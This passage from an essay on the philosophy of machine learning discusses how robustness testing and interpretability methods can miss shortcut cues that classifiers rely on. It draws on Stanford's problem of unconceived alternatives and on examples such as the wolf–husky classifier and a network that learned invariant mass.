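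Letting each input have its own limit, however small, avoids this problem, but then almost every network passes. Suppose a network gives a 95% probability that a picture shows a stop sign, and answers "yes" above 90%. Because its output varies continuously with the input, small enough changes will always leave the probability above 90%.

Hornischer finds it more promising to weight the changes by probability and to call an answer robust if it survives changes that carry more than, say, 70% of the total weight. This avoids both problems, but the tester has to decide how likely each change is as well as which changes to include. If a change of lettering gets 10% of the weight, a classifier that fails whenever the lettering changes can still count as robust. Freiesleben and Grote warn that assigning probabilities to the conditions under which a model will operate often requires information that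 is missing, or makes no sense.

### Kinds of change that nobody has conceived

Scientists often accept a theory because it explains the evidence better than its known rivals do. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that this is risky, because scientists have repeatedly failed to think of rivals that fitted their evidence just as well and that later generations accepted. One of his main examples is heredity, which Darwin and other leading nineteenth-century biologists tried to explain. If earlier scientists kept overlooking serious alternatives, today's scientists are probably overlooking some too. Stanford calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives.

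A perturbation search can find a cue that nobody has thought of, but somebody still has to think of the kind of change to search over. The tester can therefore miss cues that only an unconsidered kind of change would reveal. The short history of these searches fits Stanford's pattern. They began with small changes to pixels in 2013, and researchers had added rotations and shifts by 2017 and the output of image generators by 2018. Each addition exposed failures that a search over small pixel changes could not have found, and nothing suggests that the list is now complete.

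On this view, the advantage of a search is mainly practical. A program can try many thousands of changes after a person has made a handful of decisions, but the person's blind spots still affect those decisions. Some of them come well before the search, and a search over inputs takes them as given. Freiesleben and Grote note that developers begin by choosing what a model should predict and from what information, and that almost nobody has studied how these choices affect robustness.

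Stanford's argument concerns conclusions reached by eliminating alternatives, so it applies most directly to a search that finds nothing. A confirmed cue is less vulnerable, although its description may later be improved, as when the "bird feeder" cue proved to include red flowers. Adding a kind of change to a list also seems easier than inventing a theory of heredity, and researchers have added new kinds every few years. This is a reason to repeat an audit when new kinds of search appear, but today's tester can't infer from it how many are missing.

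A case from particle physics shows that the missing alternative can also be a concept. Boge and de Regt describe a network that learned to separate simulated collisions that produced a hypothetical new particle from ordinary ones, using basic measurements such as momenta. Physicists can combine these measurements into a quantity called the invariant mass, whose distribution has a bump if the particle is present. The network was not given this quantity, but it failed badly when researchers reweighted the data so that every value of the invariant mass was equally common. It had apparently learned to calculate the invariant mass from the basic measurements.

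The reweighting only slightly changed the other quantities the researchers plotted, so Boge and de Regt doubt that anyone who didn't already have the concept of invariant mass would have noticed the missing information. A search over the basic measurements could also have made the network fail, but a tester without the concept would probably have seen only scattered changes to many numbers. Allowing more kinds of change wouldn't have helped, because the difficulty was recognising what the changes had in common.

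### Looking inside the model

An explanationist might suggest that we examine how the model works instead of altering its inputs. In a well-known example that Grote and colleagues discuss, a classifier separated wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. If we could find this out by inspecting the network, nobody would have to think of removing the snow. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to learn how a network works by experimenting on its internal parts, much as neuroscientists do with brains.

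Boge and de Regt describe two studies by the computer scientist David Bau and colleagues. In the first, the team used images on which people had marked objects such as dogs, and looked for units in a network that became active in the marked areas. They found units specialised for dogs, although the network had learned only to classify whole scenes. In the second, they switched off more and more of the units associated with trees in an image generator, and the trees gradually disappeared from its pictures. This is good evidence that the units did what the researchers thought.

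But the tester now needs a list of concepts instead of a list of changes, because the team could match units only to things that people had marked. A unit that responded to a scanner's contrast, for example, would match none of the marked objects.

The same limit applies to a study in which a network learned to predict a pendulum's motion. The researchers forced all the network's information through a layer with only a few units, and two of these came to represent the physical constants that govern the motion. The researchers could recognise this because they already knew the equation.

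Grote and colleagues report that leading tools for explaining models sometimes give contradictory explanations, can be plainly wrong, and are open to attack. According to Freiesleben and Grote, someone can make several popular tools give any desired explanation by changing how the model behaves on inputs unlike any real data. Many of these tools work by altering an input and recording how the answer changes, so each has its own perturbation set.

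Examining a model's internals is still useful because this method has different blind spots from an input search, so each may find cues that the other misses. A program can measure or remove an internal component that nobody has named, as Neuhaus and colleagues' score correction showed, and it doesn't need a limit on how far the input may change.

Computational reliabilists doubt that we need to look inside a model. They think we may be justified in trusting one we don't understand if the test data represent the conditions of use and the right safeguards are in place. But someone has to judge whether the data represent those conditions, which is hard when we don't know what cues the model uses.

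Even a complete account of the mechanism wouldn't show whether a cue is a shortcut. Suppose a tester finds a unit that responds to the letter "L" in the corner of an X-ray and raises the predicted probability of disease. To see that this is a mistake, the tester has to know that hospitals choose their own lettering, a fact the network doesn't contain.
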